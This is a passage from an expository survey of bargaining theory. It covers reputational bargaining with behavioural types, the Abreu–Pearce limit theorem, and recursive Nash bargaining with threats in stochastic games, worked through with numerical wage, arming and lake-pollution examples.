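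Busch and Wen also show why a full folk theorem does not hold in their model. Accepting an offer ends the game, so nobody can punish a player for accepting. A player therefore accepts any offer that is at least as good for them as rejecting it. In the equilibria with the most extreme divisions, players who reach the disagreement game would play it once and then agree immediately, so only the next proposal can reward or punish what they did in it. Repeated games allow much longer punishments. Abreu and Pearce note that these alternating offers leave less room for multiple equilibria than the rules of their own 2007 model.

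If the players aren't equally patient, the method for finding the extreme equilibria needs correction. Houba and Wen (2007), in *Extreme Equilibria in a General Negotiation Model*, trace the problem to offers that a player wants rejected. In the wage example, the firm can propose about 0.68 and reach an agreement now, or make an offer that the union will refuse, pay the old wage of 0.4 for another period, and then accept 0.72. With equal discount factors, the firm is indifferent between the two. A firm less patient than the union prefers the second, because it saves money now and pays more later. Wilko Bolt had shown in 1995 that the strategies that led to the high wage are no longer an equilibrium in that case.

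Such a delay need not be wasteful, because the less patient player takes more of the payoff early and the other takes more later, which can leave both better off than any agreement that fixes constant payoffs from the start. Houba and Wen find the range of equilibrium payoffs by calculating the least that a proposer can get, which determines the other limits. They have an explicit formula for this minimum only in special cases.

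Two assumptions in the one-period calculation remove the multiplicity. The players commit to their actions before they make demands, and the demands lead to the Nash bargaining solution measured from that period's disagreement point, whatever has happened before. In the game in the table, suppose player 2 threatens the right column and player 1 considers threatening the top row instead of the bottom row. Player 1's disagreement payoff minus player 2's then falls from 0 to −0.8. If the threat lasts one period, this moves 0.4(1 − δ) from player 1 to player 2 in today's bargain. To make player 1 willing to threaten the top row, player 2 would have to give all of it back tomorrow. Player 2 could profit in Busch and Wen's model because player 1 lost less than player 2 gained, but here the loss always equals the gain because the bargained payoffs add up to the same total.

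The same reasoning rules out more elaborate arrangements based on past play. Let v be the minmax value of the difference game, and let D be the largest lead that player 1 could have over player 2 in any bargain after any history. Player 2 can hold today's lead to at most (1 − δ)v + δD by choosing the best threat in the difference game. D can't exceed this bound, so D ≤ v. Player 1 can likewise ensure a lead of at least v, so the lead is exactly v in every bargain, as in Nash's static theory.

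This argument assumes the Nash bargaining solution in each period. Nash's smoothing test is one way to justify that choice. *Equilibrium and Infeasibility* (2026) states the test exactly. An equilibrium passes if, for every smoothing of the game within a given class, the smoothed games have equilibria that approach it as the smoothing vanishes. In a repeated game, the players would have to apply the same standard in every period, including after a clash. The selection argument in Abreu and Pearce's 2015 paper addresses this problem for repeated games with contracts. Their 2007 paper instead introduces a small chance that each player is a behavioural type, who follows a fixed bargaining rule rather than maximising payoff.

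## How reputation selects one division

A bargainer who seems unable to give way can often get better terms. For example, an employer may offer more to a union whose leaders have staked their jobs on a certain wage. Leaders who have made no such commitment then have a reason to act as if they had. The theory models this with behavioural types, which are players who follow fixed rules. A rational player can imitate them, and the other player can't immediately tell the difference.

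Abreu and Pearce (2007) show that when both players can do this, they end up with almost exactly the NBWT payoffs. Unlike the one-period calculation above, their argument doesn't assume that the players apply the Nash bargaining solution in every period.

### Imitating an insistent bargainer

In *Reputational Bargaining*, Fanning and Wolitzky (2020) trace this line of research to a 1991 result by Roger Myerson. In his model, two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and there is a small chance that player 1 always demands a certain share and never accepts less. If both players are patient, a rational player 1 can get almost that share by making the same demand.

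Suppose player 1 keeps insisting on 90%. Player 2 has a reason to refuse only if player 1 is reasonably likely to give way soon. The longer player 1 insists, the more convinced player 2 becomes that the demand will never change, so player 2 must accept by some date. Just before that date, a rational player 1 would rather wait than give way, so player 2 gains nothing by holding out for those last moments and accepts earlier. The same reasoning applies to the earlier date, and so on back to the start.

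*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) analyses the case where both players may be insistent, with several possible insistent types on each side. The players enter a war of attrition, in which each imitates an insistent type and waits for the other to concede. The result doesn't depend on when each player can make offers, as long as both can make them often.

As the insistent types become rare, the delay disappears. If the types cover a wide enough range of demands, the players' shares are inversely proportional to their interest rates. A player with a rate of 5% gets two-thirds of the pie against one with a rate of 10%, as in Rubinstein's game with frequent offers. Shinsuke Kambe reached the same division in a 1999 model in which each player freely chooses a demand and then has a small chance of becoming committed to it.

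Nothing happens in these models while the players wait, so the players have no threats to carry out. Abreu and Pearce add threats by using the repeated game from the previous section, in which either player can accept the other's demand at any moment.

### The limit theorem

Before the first round, each player now announces a bargaining posture, a rule for choosing demands and actions after any history. Player i is a behavioural type with small probability zᵢ. Behavioural types announce their true posture and always follow it, while rational players can announce any possible posture and abandon it later.

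One possible posture on each side is the NBWT posture. A player with this posture demands the NBWT payoff in every round, accepts nothing less, and carries out the Nash threat while waiting.

Abreu and Pearce prove that all perfect Bayesian equilibrium payoffs converge to the NBWT payoffs as z₁ and z₂ go to zero, provided that neither probability exceeds a fixed multiple of the other. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires players to act rationally after every history, given beliefs that they update by Bayes' rule where it applies. The other behavioural types make almost no difference, and the players don't have to be patient. A rational player can secure nearly the NBWT payoff by announcing the NBWT posture and sticking to it.

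### Who concedes first

The proof is simplest when every behavioural type is stationary, meaning that it always makes the same demand and plays the same action. Suppose the players have announced incompatible demands u₁ and u₂. Let player 1's demand leave c₂ for player 2, and player 2's demand leave c₁ for player 1. While they wait, their actions give them payoffs of d₁ and d₂ per round.

Abreu and Pearce assume here that every posture penalizes refusal, so a player earns less by waiting than by accepting, whatever action the player chooses. The first player to drop their posture is then in the same position as player 2 in Myerson's model and might as well accept the other's offer immediately, so the only remaining decision is when to concede.

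By waiting a little longer, player 2 loses c₂ − d₂ per unit of time. If player 1 concedes in the meantime, player 2 gains u₂ − c₂ in every later period, which is worth (u₂ − c₂)/r at interest rate r. Player 2 is indifferent between waiting and conceding when player 1 concedes at the rate

λ₁ = r(c₂ − d₂)/(u₂ − c₂).

Likewise, player 1 is indifferent between waiting and conceding when player 2 concedes at the rate λ₂ = r(c₁ − d₁)/(u₁ − c₁). In equilibrium, both players must be indifferent, so they concede at random times at these rates.

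Behavioural types never concede, so the longer player 1 holds out, the more likely it seems that player 1 is one of them. This probability, player 1's reputation, grows at the rate λ₁. A player who concedes faster is in a stronger position because holding out is better evidence of commitment when a rational player would probably have conceded by now.

Both reputations must reach certainty at the same time, since a rational player who was sure of facing a behavioural type would concede at once. If player 2's reputation would otherwise get there later, player 2 has to concede with some probability at the very start. If player 2 then doesn't concede, player 2's reputation jumps by just enough to catch up. With initial reputations η₁ and η₂, the probability that player 2 concedes immediately is

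1 − η₂/η₁^(λ₂/λ₁),

or zero if this is negative.

In the wage dispute from the previous section, output is worth 1 per period, the old wage is 0.4, and a strike leaves both sides with nothing. NBWT gives each side 0.5. If the union strikes and demands 0.75 while the firm demands its NBWT payoff of 0.5, the firm concedes at the rate r(0.5 − 0)/(0.75 − 0.5) = 2r, and the union at the rate r(0.25 − 0)/(0.5 − 0.25) = r.

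If each side initially has a 1% chance of being committed, the union concedes immediately with probability 1 − 0.01/0.01^(1/2), or 90%. If each chance is 0.01%, that probability rises to 99%. The firm's expected payoff is 0.475 in the first case and 0.4975 in the second. A rational union gains nothing by demanding 0.75, since its expected payoff is 0.5 in both cases and it is indifferent between fighting and accepting the firm's offer at the start.

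If the initial chances are 1% and the union does not concede at once, the firm raises its estimate of the probability that the union is committed from 1% to 10%. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the firm then concedes at a rate of only 10% a year and the union at 5%, so the strike may last for years. Abreu and Pearce's theorem implies that such strikes waste little on average, because they become rarer as behavioural types become rarer.

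The actions matter as much as the demands. If the union demanded 0.5 but worked at the old wage while waiting, the firm would earn 0.6 per period during the dispute and only 0.5 by conceding, so it would never concede. A strike lowers the union's payoff by 0.4 per period and the firm's by 0.6. In general, an action that lowers the opponent's payoff raises the player's own concession rate, and an action that lowers the player's own payoff raises the opponent's concession rate. A good action therefore hurts the opponent a lot and the player only a little, as a good threat does in Nash's theory.

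### Why the NBWT posture wins

With transferable utility, a short calculation shows that the NBWT posture always has the faster rate against a greedier opponent. Let s be the total to be shared and v the minmax value of the difference game. Player 1 demands (s + v)/2, which leaves c₂ = (s − v)/2 for player 2. Suppose player 2 demands more than this by an amount g. Player 2's demand then leaves player 1 with c₁ = (s + v)/2 − g. If either player concedes, the other gains g, so both rates have g in the denominator, and

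λ₁ − λ₂ = r[g + (d₁ − d₂) − v]/g.

Player 1's Nash threat ensures that d₁ − d₂ is at least v, whatever action player 2 chooses. Player 1's rate is therefore higher by at least r.

Suppose both players start with the same reputation η. Player 2 fails to concede at the start with probability η^(1 − λ₂/λ₁). The exponent is positive because λ₁ is larger than λ₂, so this probability goes to zero as η does. The same holds if player 2's starting reputation is a fixed multiple of player 1's, because the faster growth of player 1's reputation eventually outweighs any such multiple. Without transferable utility, Abreu and Pearce get the same ranking of the rates from the slopes of the feasible set's boundary.

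How rare the behavioural types have to be depends on how much the opponent demands. Suppose the firm demands 0.55 instead, and the union demands 0.5 and strikes. The union's rate is then 10r, only slightly higher than the firm's 9r, so with initial reputations of 1% the firm concedes at once with a probability of only about 37%. But the union's expected payoff is still about 0.47, because it gets 0.45 even when it has to accept the firm's offer.

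In Kambe's model, an advantage in reputation can fade slowly as the players' chances of becoming committed shrink. As Fanning and Wolitzky describe it, the players choose compatible demands that leave neither ahead in the race to build a reputation. If two equally patient players have chances of 1% and 0.01% of becoming committed, they get two-thirds and one-third of the pie. If the chances are one in 100 million and one in 10 billion, the ratio is still 100, but the shares are about 56% and 44%. "Small enough" may therefore mean extremely small if one player is much more likely to be committed than the other.

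A greedy opponent could also gain by announcing a posture that rational players hardly ever announce. Anyone who announces it is probably committed, so a rational player 2 who adopted it would start the war of attrition with a large advantage. Abreu and Pearce point out that player 1 rarely meets such a player, almost by definition, so these encounters have little effect on player 1's average payoff. Each player can thus secure nearly the NBWT payoff. Since the NBWT payoffs are efficient, neither player can get much more without the other getting less.

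### Postures that change over time

Real bargainers may set deadlines, harden their position or reward concessions instead of always repeating one demand. Abreu and Pearce also allow types that follow such rules, if a machine with finitely many internal states could carry them out. The limit payoffs stay the same, and a player can still secure them with the simple NBWT posture.

The proof is much harder, because a player facing a changing posture may want to wait for a better offer, or to drop its own posture without accepting the current offer. In the wage dispute, suppose the firm demands 0.5 and the union strikes throughout, but the union lowers its offer to the firm from 0.3 to 0.25 on one date and later raises it back to 0.3. The firm will let the offer of 0.3 lapse only if the probability that the union concedes when the offer falls is at least 20%, since 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.3.

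Before the offer goes back up, there is a period in which the firm won't accept 0.25, because 0.3 is coming. The union would rather concede at the start of this period than wait through it, unless the firm will concede at the end with a high enough probability, which here has to be 50%. If neither side concedes on either occasion, the union's reputation grows by a factor of 1.25 and the firm's by a factor of 2, so changing its offer has put the union further behind. Abreu and Pearce show a similar result for any sequence of changes, except one-off drops in the offer, whose effect becomes negligible as the types become rare.

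### How far the assumptions carry

The NBWT type, or a type close to it, must be possible on each side, because otherwise a player may have no suitable posture to imitate. In Abreu and Gul's model, for example, if two players are equally patient and the only possible insistent demands are 40% and 70%, the general argument guarantees each player only 40%. It seems plausible that some people insist on a fairly moderate demand.

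Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, ran laboratory experiments based on Abreu and Gul's model and found that subjects imitated the obstinate types that the experimenters introduced. That model has no threats, so the experiments don't test the NBWT prediction itself.

A more demanding assumption is that behavioural types announce themselves truthfully. *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts* (Wolitzky, 2011) drops this assumption and adds "soft" types, who at first look like tough types but concede at random times. In one example, two players each get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. The NBWT payoffs are 1 each, and the tough type demands 1 and defects while waiting.

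Suppose that nine out of ten behavioural types are soft, and that rational players reveal at the start that they are rational. A player who doesn't is then presumably a behavioural type, and probably a soft one. The opponent could accept 1 immediately but may prefer to demand 2 and wait for a concession. In Wolitzky's example, the soft types concede just often enough to make waiting worthwhile, until only the tough type could still be holding out. By then, the delay has reduced an agreement to a tenth of its initial value.

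A rational player who imitates the tough type therefore gets at most 0.1. This is too little to rule out a bad bargain, so any efficient division that gives each player between 0.1 and 1.9 can be an equilibrium. This holds however rare behavioural types are, because the argument depends only on the fraction of them that are soft. Wolitzky proves a similar result for finite games in general, and it also holds when players are very patient.

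The original theorem still holds if soft types are only a small fraction of the behavioural types. Wolitzky leaves open how large that fraction can be before the theorem fails. People often declare a final offer and later go back on it, so I don't expect soft types to be rare in most negotiations.

Abreu and Pearce also assume that players can observe each other's mixed actions, which matters only when a Nash threat involves randomization. Suppose a country threatens to close a border crossing on half of all days, chosen at random. If it keeps the crossing open for a week, its neighbour can't tell whether this was chance or a departure from the threat. Abreu and Pearce suggest that players could use randomizing devices that others can check afterwards.

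Reputation can stop affecting the division if the players can walk away. *Lecture 8* (Pei, 2023) presents a 2002 result by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel, who added an outside option to a model with one insistent type on each side. Suppose two equally patient players can each imitate a type that demands 80%, and both get 30% if either walks away. A rational player would rather walk away than accept 20%, so nobody can gain by imitating the insistent type. The players instead agree on Rubinstein's division, which is close to half each.

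Without outside options, equally patient players in Abreu and Gul's model also get about half each, so reputation doesn't change the prediction in that case. It might change the prediction in a game with threats, where many divisions are possible without reputation. The outcome probably depends heavily on which types exist, since a player would still prefer to accept 40% from someone who demands only 60%.

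Finally, the players need binding contracts. Chan (2000), in *On the Non-Existence of Reputation Effects in Two-Person Infinitely-Repeated Games*, shows that without them, the folk theorem holds for equally patient players even when both have a small amount of private information. Chan explains that a player can respond to a possible behavioural type with an action that hurts a player who imitates that type. If the players are about equally patient, establishing a reputation may take too long to benefit the imitator.

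Contracts help because a player who accepts an offer knows what will follow. Without a contract, as Abreu and Pearce explain, a player can't guarantee the other any particular share of future payoffs. Once both have revealed that they are rational, they play the ordinary repeated game, with all its equilibria. In a 2002 paper, Abreu and Pearce recovered the NBWT payoffs without contracts, but only by restricting what players can expect to happen after both have revealed that they are rational.

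None of these works proves the reputation theorem for stochastic games. The extension that Abreu and Pearce mention in their 2015 paper relies on Nash's suggestion for selecting an equilibrium, not on reputation. A version with reputation would have to allow the state to change while the players hold out. In the lake dispute, a country might refuse an offer this year because it expects a better one if the lake is clean next year. The NBWT posture would also need a separate demand and threat for each state, and these depend on the bargains the players would strike in the states that may follow.

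## Defining the solution recursively over states

When the state can change, the players can judge a threat only if they know what they would agree on in each state that might follow. Those agreements also depend on threats and on the agreements in later states.

The bargains in all states are solved for together. The bargain in each state must be the one that Nash's theory gives when the players expect that, if they disagree, they will later make the bargains specified for the other states.

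### One bargaining problem for each state

The feasible set F(s) contains the discounted average payoffs that the players can reach from state s by coordinating their actions. Kohlberg and Neyman (2015) show that a finite list of joint plans is enough to find this set. Each plan assigns one pair of actions to every state, and the players use that pair whenever they are in that state. F(s) consists of the payoff pairs from these plans and all averages of those pairs. A game with two states and four pairs of actions in each has 16 such plans.

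Let v(s) be the pair of payoffs on which the players would agree in s. Suppose they choose threats m but fail to agree. They carry out the threats for one period, the game moves to a state s′, and they bargain again there. The disagreement point in s is therefore

d(s, m) = (1 − δ)g(s, m) + δE[v(s′)],

where E[v(s′)] is the average of the bargains in the possible next states, weighted by the probabilities of reaching them from s when the players use m.

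A recursive solution specifies threats and a bargain v(s) for every state, such that:

- the threats in s are an equilibrium of the threat game there, in which each player judges a threat by the bargain it leads to
- v(s) is the Nash bargaining solution for F(s) and the disagreement point d(s, m) from those threats.

If the bargains in the next states were already known, each state could be solved as a separate copy of Nash's 1953 game. Each pair of actions would give the current payoffs plus the discounted value of the next bargain, and Nash's argument would lead to a single pair of bargained payoffs. But the game may move from one state to another and back. In the lake dispute, the bargains over a clean lake and a dirty lake therefore depend on each other.

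This circularity disappears if the game has a known last period. The players can solve that period as a static game, use the results as the continuation values one period earlier, and work backwards. Without a last period, they have to find mutually consistent bargains for all states. With only one state, this gives Nash's static division, the same answer as the one-period calculation for repeated games.

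An agreement in this model is a binding contract that covers all later play. Players who have signed one don't bargain again when the state changes, so v(s′) matters in s only through what players expect after a disagreement.

### Two separate equations when players can make payments

With transferable utility, the difference between the players' bargained payoffs equals the difference between their disagreement payoffs. Let D(s) = v₁(s) − v₂(s) be player 1's lead in state s. If the players choose threats m, their lead in today's bargain is

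(1 − δ)[g₁(s, m) − g₂(s, m)] + δE[D(s′)].

As in the static theory, the players compete over this number, and the total they share does not appear in it. Let V(s) be the largest joint payoff from state s onward. The recursion then separates into two equations:

V(s) = max over a of {(1 − δ)[g₁(s, a) + g₂(s, a)] + δE[V(s′)]}

D(s) = val over m of {(1 − δ)[g₁(s, m) − g₂(s, m)] + δE[D(s′)]}.

Here "val" is the minmax value of the zero-sum game with those payoffs. The bargained payoffs are (V(s) + D(s))/2 for player 1 and (V(s) − D(s))/2 for player 2, as in the static formula.

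The equation for V describes the problem of a single planner who controls both players and maximises their joint payoff. Suppose the two countries earn a total of 3 per year when the lake is clean. When it is dirty, they earn 1 if they keep dumping and 0 if they spend a year cleaning it. With δ = 0.8, a clean lake is worth 3. A dirty lake is worth 1 if they never clean it and 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 if they clean it now, so the planner cleans it.

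The equation for D is the one Shapley used in 1953 to solve zero-sum stochastic games. It applies because the bargainers' difference game, played over many states, is a zero-sum stochastic game.

Shapley's equation has exactly one solution. Suppose two sets of leads both satisfied it, and the largest gap between them in any state was 1. With δ = 0.8, the payoffs in every cell on the right-hand side would differ by at most 0.8, and so would the minmax values. But these values are the leads themselves, which differ by 1 in some state, so there cannot be two solutions. For the same reason, one can find the solution by starting from any guess for D, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating the calculation with the result, which shrinks the error by at least a fifth each time.

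The joint payoff V does not depend on either player's bargaining power, because a binding contract lets the players carry out the best joint plan however they divide the proceeds. In Miller and Watson's theory of repeated games with negotiation, a disagreement also lasts only until the next negotiation, but the welfare players can attain depends critically on their relative bargaining weights.

### A threat to arm

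Two players have a discount factor of 0.8 and can earn a total of 2 per period if they agree. The game starts in state A, where both get 0 during a disagreement. In any period of disagreement in A, player 1 can arm, which reduces its payoff by 1 and moves the game permanently to state B. In B, player 1 can hold the disagreement payoffs at 0 for itself and −2 for player 2, whatever player 2 does.

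In B, player 1's lead is 2, so player 1 gets (2 + 2)/2 = 2 and player 2 gets (2 − 2)/2 = 0. Player 1 takes the entire joint payoff because player 2 would lose 2 per period without an agreement.

In A, player 1 can threaten to wait or to arm. Arming gives a lead of

0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 2 = −0.2 + 1.6 = 1.4.

Waiting preserves only four-fifths of the lead player 1 has in A, so it can't be better when arming gives a positive lead. Therefore D(A) = 1.4, and the division is 1.7 for player 1 and 0.3 for player 2. The disagreement point gives the same division. If talks fail and player 1 arms, player 1 expects −0.2 + 1.6 = 1.4 and player 2 expects 0. Agreement adds 0.6, which the players split equally.

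The players agree at once, so player 1 never arms. But player 2 gets 0.7 less than under an equal division, because player 1 could arm. Someone who looked only at the current state, where the players' positions are identical, could not explain the unequal terms.

If the game had a known last period, arming would be useless in that period, because player 1 would have no time to use the weapons. With two periods left, arming would give player 1 a lead of only 0.12. With ten left, the lead would be about 1.19, and it approaches 1.4 as the horizon gets longer.

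Patience matters because the loss from arming comes before the benefit. With discount factor δ, arming gives player 1 a lead of 2δ − (1 − δ) = 3δ − 1, which is 0.5 at δ = 0.5. If δ is below one third, threatening to arm would weaken player 1's position, so player 1 threatens to wait and the players share equally.

Player 1 would also want to carry out the threat to arm. If talks failed today, arming would be worth 1.4 to player 1, and waiting to bargain again in A would be worth 0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36. The threat therefore needs no commitment, unlike many threats in Nash's static theory. But if arming cost 2, the division in A would be 1.6 and 0.4, and after a breakdown player 1 would get 1.2 by arming and 1.28 by waiting. Player 1 would rather wait, so the theory would again need players who commit to their threats for one period.

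The same comparison shows when real arming could occur. Suppose the players can't sign anything this period, perhaps because the negotiators don't meet until next year. With the original cost of 1, player 1 arms, because 1.4 is more than 1.36. Player 2 loses 0.24, since it would otherwise receive 0.3 from the next period onward. Player 1 gains only 0.04 from arming, so both would be better off if player 2 could pay player 1 not to arm.

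Arming might also fail. Suppose it succeeds only half the time and otherwise leaves the players in A. The lead in A then appears on both sides of the equation:

D(A) = −0.2 + 0.8 × [½ × 2 + ½ × D(A)].

The solution is D(A) = 1, so the players receive 1.5 and 0.5. Player 1 loses one unit when an attempt fails, but the threat remains because player 1 can try again next period.

Now suppose that arming works unless player 2 stops it. In any period of disagreement in A, player 2 can guard against arming at a cost of 0.6. If player 1 tries to arm while player 2 guards, player 1 pays the cost of 1 and the game stays in A. Both players now have a choice, so the value of a full zero-sum game determines D(A). If x stands for D(A), each pair of threats gives player 1 the following lead:

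| | Player 2 does nothing | Player 2 guards |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 waits | 0.8x | 0.12 + 0.8x |
| Player 1 arms | 1.4 | −0.08 + 0.8x |

The minmax value of this table must equal x, which happens only at x = 0.5. Player 1 then threatens to arm with probability 1/10, and player 2 threatens to guard with probability 5/6. Player 1 receives 1.25 and player 2 receives 0.75. Being able to guard raises player 2's payoff from 0.3 to 0.75, even though neither player arms or guards when they agree at once. If guarding were free, they would share equally.

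### How future power changes earlier bargains

In *Implementing the Nash Program in Stochastic Games* (circulated in 2009 and again in 2013), Abreu and Pearce extend both parts of Nash's theory, the axioms and the negotiation game, from repeated games to stochastic games. Their main result gives conditions on the game's structure under which the axioms and the negotiation game support the same unique division of the surplus.

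Both arguments can be applied state by state. Given the bargains the players expect in the next states, each pair of threats in the current state determines a disagreement point. Nash's axioms then apply to that state's bargaining problem as they do to a static one. In the negotiation game, the players' demands in each period form a copy of Nash's demand game with the same disagreement point. Abreu and Pearce apply Nash's smoothing to these demands, and a single stationary equilibrium remains as the uncertainty vanishes. The doubts about smoothing in the static game apply here too.

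Abreu and Pearce also study simple classes of games to show how bargaining power in a later part of the game passes to the period before it and affects what players do there. With payments, Shapley's equation describes this transfer. A lead that player 1 could reach next period is worth δ times as much today, minus the cost of the step toward it, weighted by 1 − δ. Suppose that arming takes several periods of work and costs 1 in each of them. With δ = 0.8, the bargains at the start are:

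| Periods of work needed | Player 1's lead | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1.46 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A weapons programme that is five periods from completion has no effect on the bargain, because threatening to start it would put player 1 at a small disadvantage. If player 1 had already completed one of the five periods of work, threatening to complete the remaining four would be worthwhile. A player can therefore gain from having finished part of a programme that was not worth threatening to start, because carrying out the threat now requires only the remaining work.

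In one of Abreu and Pearce's examples, a bargainer extorts resources from an apparently stronger competitor. A small change to the arming game produces a similar effect. As in the earlier case, arming takes one period and player 2 can't guard against it, but player 2 now earns 1 per period while the players disagree in A. Player 1 still earns nothing there, or −1 in a period when it arms. If A were the only state, player 2 would earn 1 more than player 1 in each period of disagreement, and they would agree on 0.5 for player 1 and 1.5 for player 2.

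With the option to arm, player 1's lead is 0.2 × (−1 − 1) + 0.8 × 2 = 1.2, so player 1 gets 1.6 and player 2 gets 0.4. Player 2 keeps its income during the dispute only as long as player 1 chooses not to arm. Similarly, a company with little revenue might get good terms from a much larger one if it could soon hold a patent the larger company needs.

A player who is weaker now can get the larger share only if it could reach a state in which it would be stronger. If player 2 has an action in every state that keeps player 1's current payoff from exceeding player 2's, then player 2 can prevent player 1 from ever having a lead, and player 1 can't get more than half of the joint payoff.

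### Threats that cover the whole game

Kohlberg and Neyman define a two-player solution more directly, by treating the whole stochastic game as one large game. A threat is a plan for every period and every possible history. If talks fail, the players carry out their plans forever and never bargain again. The disagreement point is the pair of discounted payoffs from those plans, and the players choose their threats and divide the gains as in Nash's static theory.

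Nash's proof that the solution is unique requires only one property of the game, that the zero-sum contests between the players have minmax values. Shapley's theorem shows that these values exist in stochastic games with discounting. As Kohlberg and Neyman point out, the proof therefore applies to these games too, so every two-player stochastic game has exactly one such solution, whether or not the players can make payments. They extend the definition to more players by letting groups threaten one another.

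In the original arming game, player 1 threatens to arm and then to hold player 2 at −2 forever. The disagreement payoffs are −0.2 for player 1 and 0.8 × (−2) = −1.6 for player 2. Agreement adds 3.8 to their total, and each player gets half of that gain, so the division is 1.7 and 0.3. The recursive solution reached the same division from disagreement payoffs of 1.4 and 0.

The two methods always agree when utility is transferable. If the players could bargain again after a breakdown, both would gain the same amount from the new agreement. This would raise both disagreement payoffs equally without changing today's division, which depends on those payoffs only through their difference. Formally, the lead in Kohlberg and Neyman's solution is the minmax value of the whole difference game, and Shapley proved that this value satisfies the same equation as D(s).

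The methods also lead to the same threats and differ only in how long a threat binds. Shapley showed that a player who uses the best one-period threat for the current state in every period plays the whole difference game optimally. In both methods, player 1 threatens to arm in A and to harm player 2 in B.

This difference makes player 1's threat to arm more credible in the recursive version, where player 1 would arm after a breakdown because a better bargain would follow. If no further bargain were possible, player 1 would get −0.2 from arming and 0 from waiting, so it would have to be bound to the threat. The recursive version therefore supports the division with payments better than the whole-game version does, although both give the same numbers.

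### Very patient players

Kohlberg and Neyman also define a solution for players who don't discount, and show that discounted solutions approach it as the discount rate goes to zero. In the arming game, player 1 pays the cost of arming only once, so the cost hardly matters to a very patient player. At δ = 0.99, player 1's lead in A is 1.97, and as δ goes to 1 it approaches 2, which is player 1's lead in B.

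Without discounting, the whole-game threats can be much more complicated. Suppose, for example, that the players' difference game is the Big Match, a well-known zero-sum game that Kohlberg and Neyman discuss. In each period, player 2 chooses left or right while player 1 either continues or stops. If player 1 continues, its lead for that period is 0 against left and 1 against right, and the game goes on. If player 1 stops, its lead is fixed forever, at 1 if player 2 chose left in that period and at 0 if player 2 chose right.

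The value is ½ for every discount factor. At δ = 0.99, player 1 can secure ½ by stopping with a probability of about 1% in each period. But that strategy does badly for a much more patient player, because player 2 can always choose right, which gives player 1 a lead of 1 for about a hundred periods and 0 forever afterwards. Never stopping doesn't help either, since player 2 can always choose left. No fixed probability of stopping secures more than about 0 for a player who is patient enough.

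David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed in 1968 that player 1 can still secure almost ½ with a strategy that depends on past play. In 1981, Jean-François Mertens and Neyman proved that every zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions has a value that a single strategy can nearly secure for all sufficiently low discount rates and all sufficiently long finite games. Players who don't know exactly how long their dispute will last can therefore have a well-defined division, but their threats may have to depend on more than the current state.

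### Why the methods can differ without payments

If players can't pay each other, they may not gain equally when they bargain again after a breakdown. The recursive solution and Kohlberg and Neyman's solution can then differ, as the following game shows. The players start in state A and have a discount factor of 0.8. Player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column.

| State A | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
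| Top | 10, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 10 |

The game stays in A if the players choose top and left or bottom and right. Otherwise, it moves permanently to state B:

| State B | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 8, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |

In both states, player 1 threatens top and player 2 threatens right, so each gets nothing in a period of disagreement. In B, the players can coordinate on any weighted average of (8, 0) and (0, 2). The product rule gives each player half of the most it could get, so the bargain is (4, 1).

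A breakdown in A moves the game to B, where the players agree on (4, 1). The disagreement point in A is therefore 0.8 × (4, 1) = (3.2, 0.8). The payoffs in every efficient bargain in A add up to 10, so agreement adds 6 to the players' combined payoff. The players can share this gain equally by randomizing between the two good cells, which gives the recursive solution (6.2, 3.8).

Under Kohlberg and Neyman's rules, the players don't bargain again in B. Their threats give them (0, 0) forever, so they agree on (5, 5) in A. If they could pay each other, the recursive solution would also be (5, 5). They would share the best total in B, 8, equally, so the disagreement point in A would be (3.2, 3.2), which favours neither player.

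The difference comes from the weights that both methods use in place of payments. In A, a unit of payoff counts the same for both players, because an efficient bargain can give one player a unit more only by giving the other a unit less. In B, giving player 2 one more unit means giving player 1 four fewer. The recursive solution uses each state's own weights, so in B it counts a unit of player 2's payoff four times as much as a unit of player 1's. Kohlberg and Neyman use a single pair of weights for the whole game that starts in A. They don't need separate weights in B, because no bargaining takes place there after a breakdown.

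The better answer depends on what the players can do after a breakdown. The division (5, 5) is reasonable if a failed negotiation ends all chance of agreement. If the players can negotiate again in B, player 1 would lose less from a breakdown than player 2 and can hold out for more than 5. Most disputes seem closer to the second case, since it's hard to see why two players would receive nothing forever when they could still agree on (4, 1).

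Payments also make it easier to keep a long agreement in line with the bargains players would strike later. An agreement is called subgame consistent if the rule that produced it would still select the rest of the agreement in every state it leads to. Suppose the best joint plan in the arming game gives player 1 the weapons at no cost, perhaps as a by-product of a shared project, and so moves the players to B. From the next period onward, player 1 would then get 2 per period in a new bargain. The players can allow for this by giving player 1 only 0.5 this period and player 2 the other 1.5. Player 1's average payoff is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.7, as the bargain in A requires.

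If the players can't pay one another, there may be no joint action that gives them the shares they need this period. Yeung and Petrosyan describe finding subgame-consistent solutions in such games as extremely strenuous. They also mention a recursive Nash bargaining solution that Gerhard Sorger proposed in 2006 for players who manage a productive asset over many periods and can't compensate one another. A binding contract makes subgame consistency less important, because the players can't reopen the agreement when the state changes.

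The recursive solution requires less commitment than the whole-game version, but without payments its uniqueness is harder to prove. Kohlberg and Neyman solve only one bargaining problem for each starting state, and Nash's uniqueness proof applies to it. In the recursion, a change in the bargain that players expect next period can change both today's disagreement point and the weights that apply there. This can in turn change the bargains on which next period's expectations depend. Shapley's argument no longer rules out several consistent sets of bargains, so Abreu and Pearce need further conditions on the game.

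## When the recursive solution is unique

Uniqueness could mean that only one set of bargains, with one bargain for each state, satisfies the recursive definition. It could also mean that only one pair of threats supports those bargains, or that the negotiation game, in which players choose threats and demands period by period, has only one pair of equilibrium payoffs. One kind of uniqueness doesn't guarantee the others. For example, several threats can lead to the same division.

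### Why payments leave only one set of bargains

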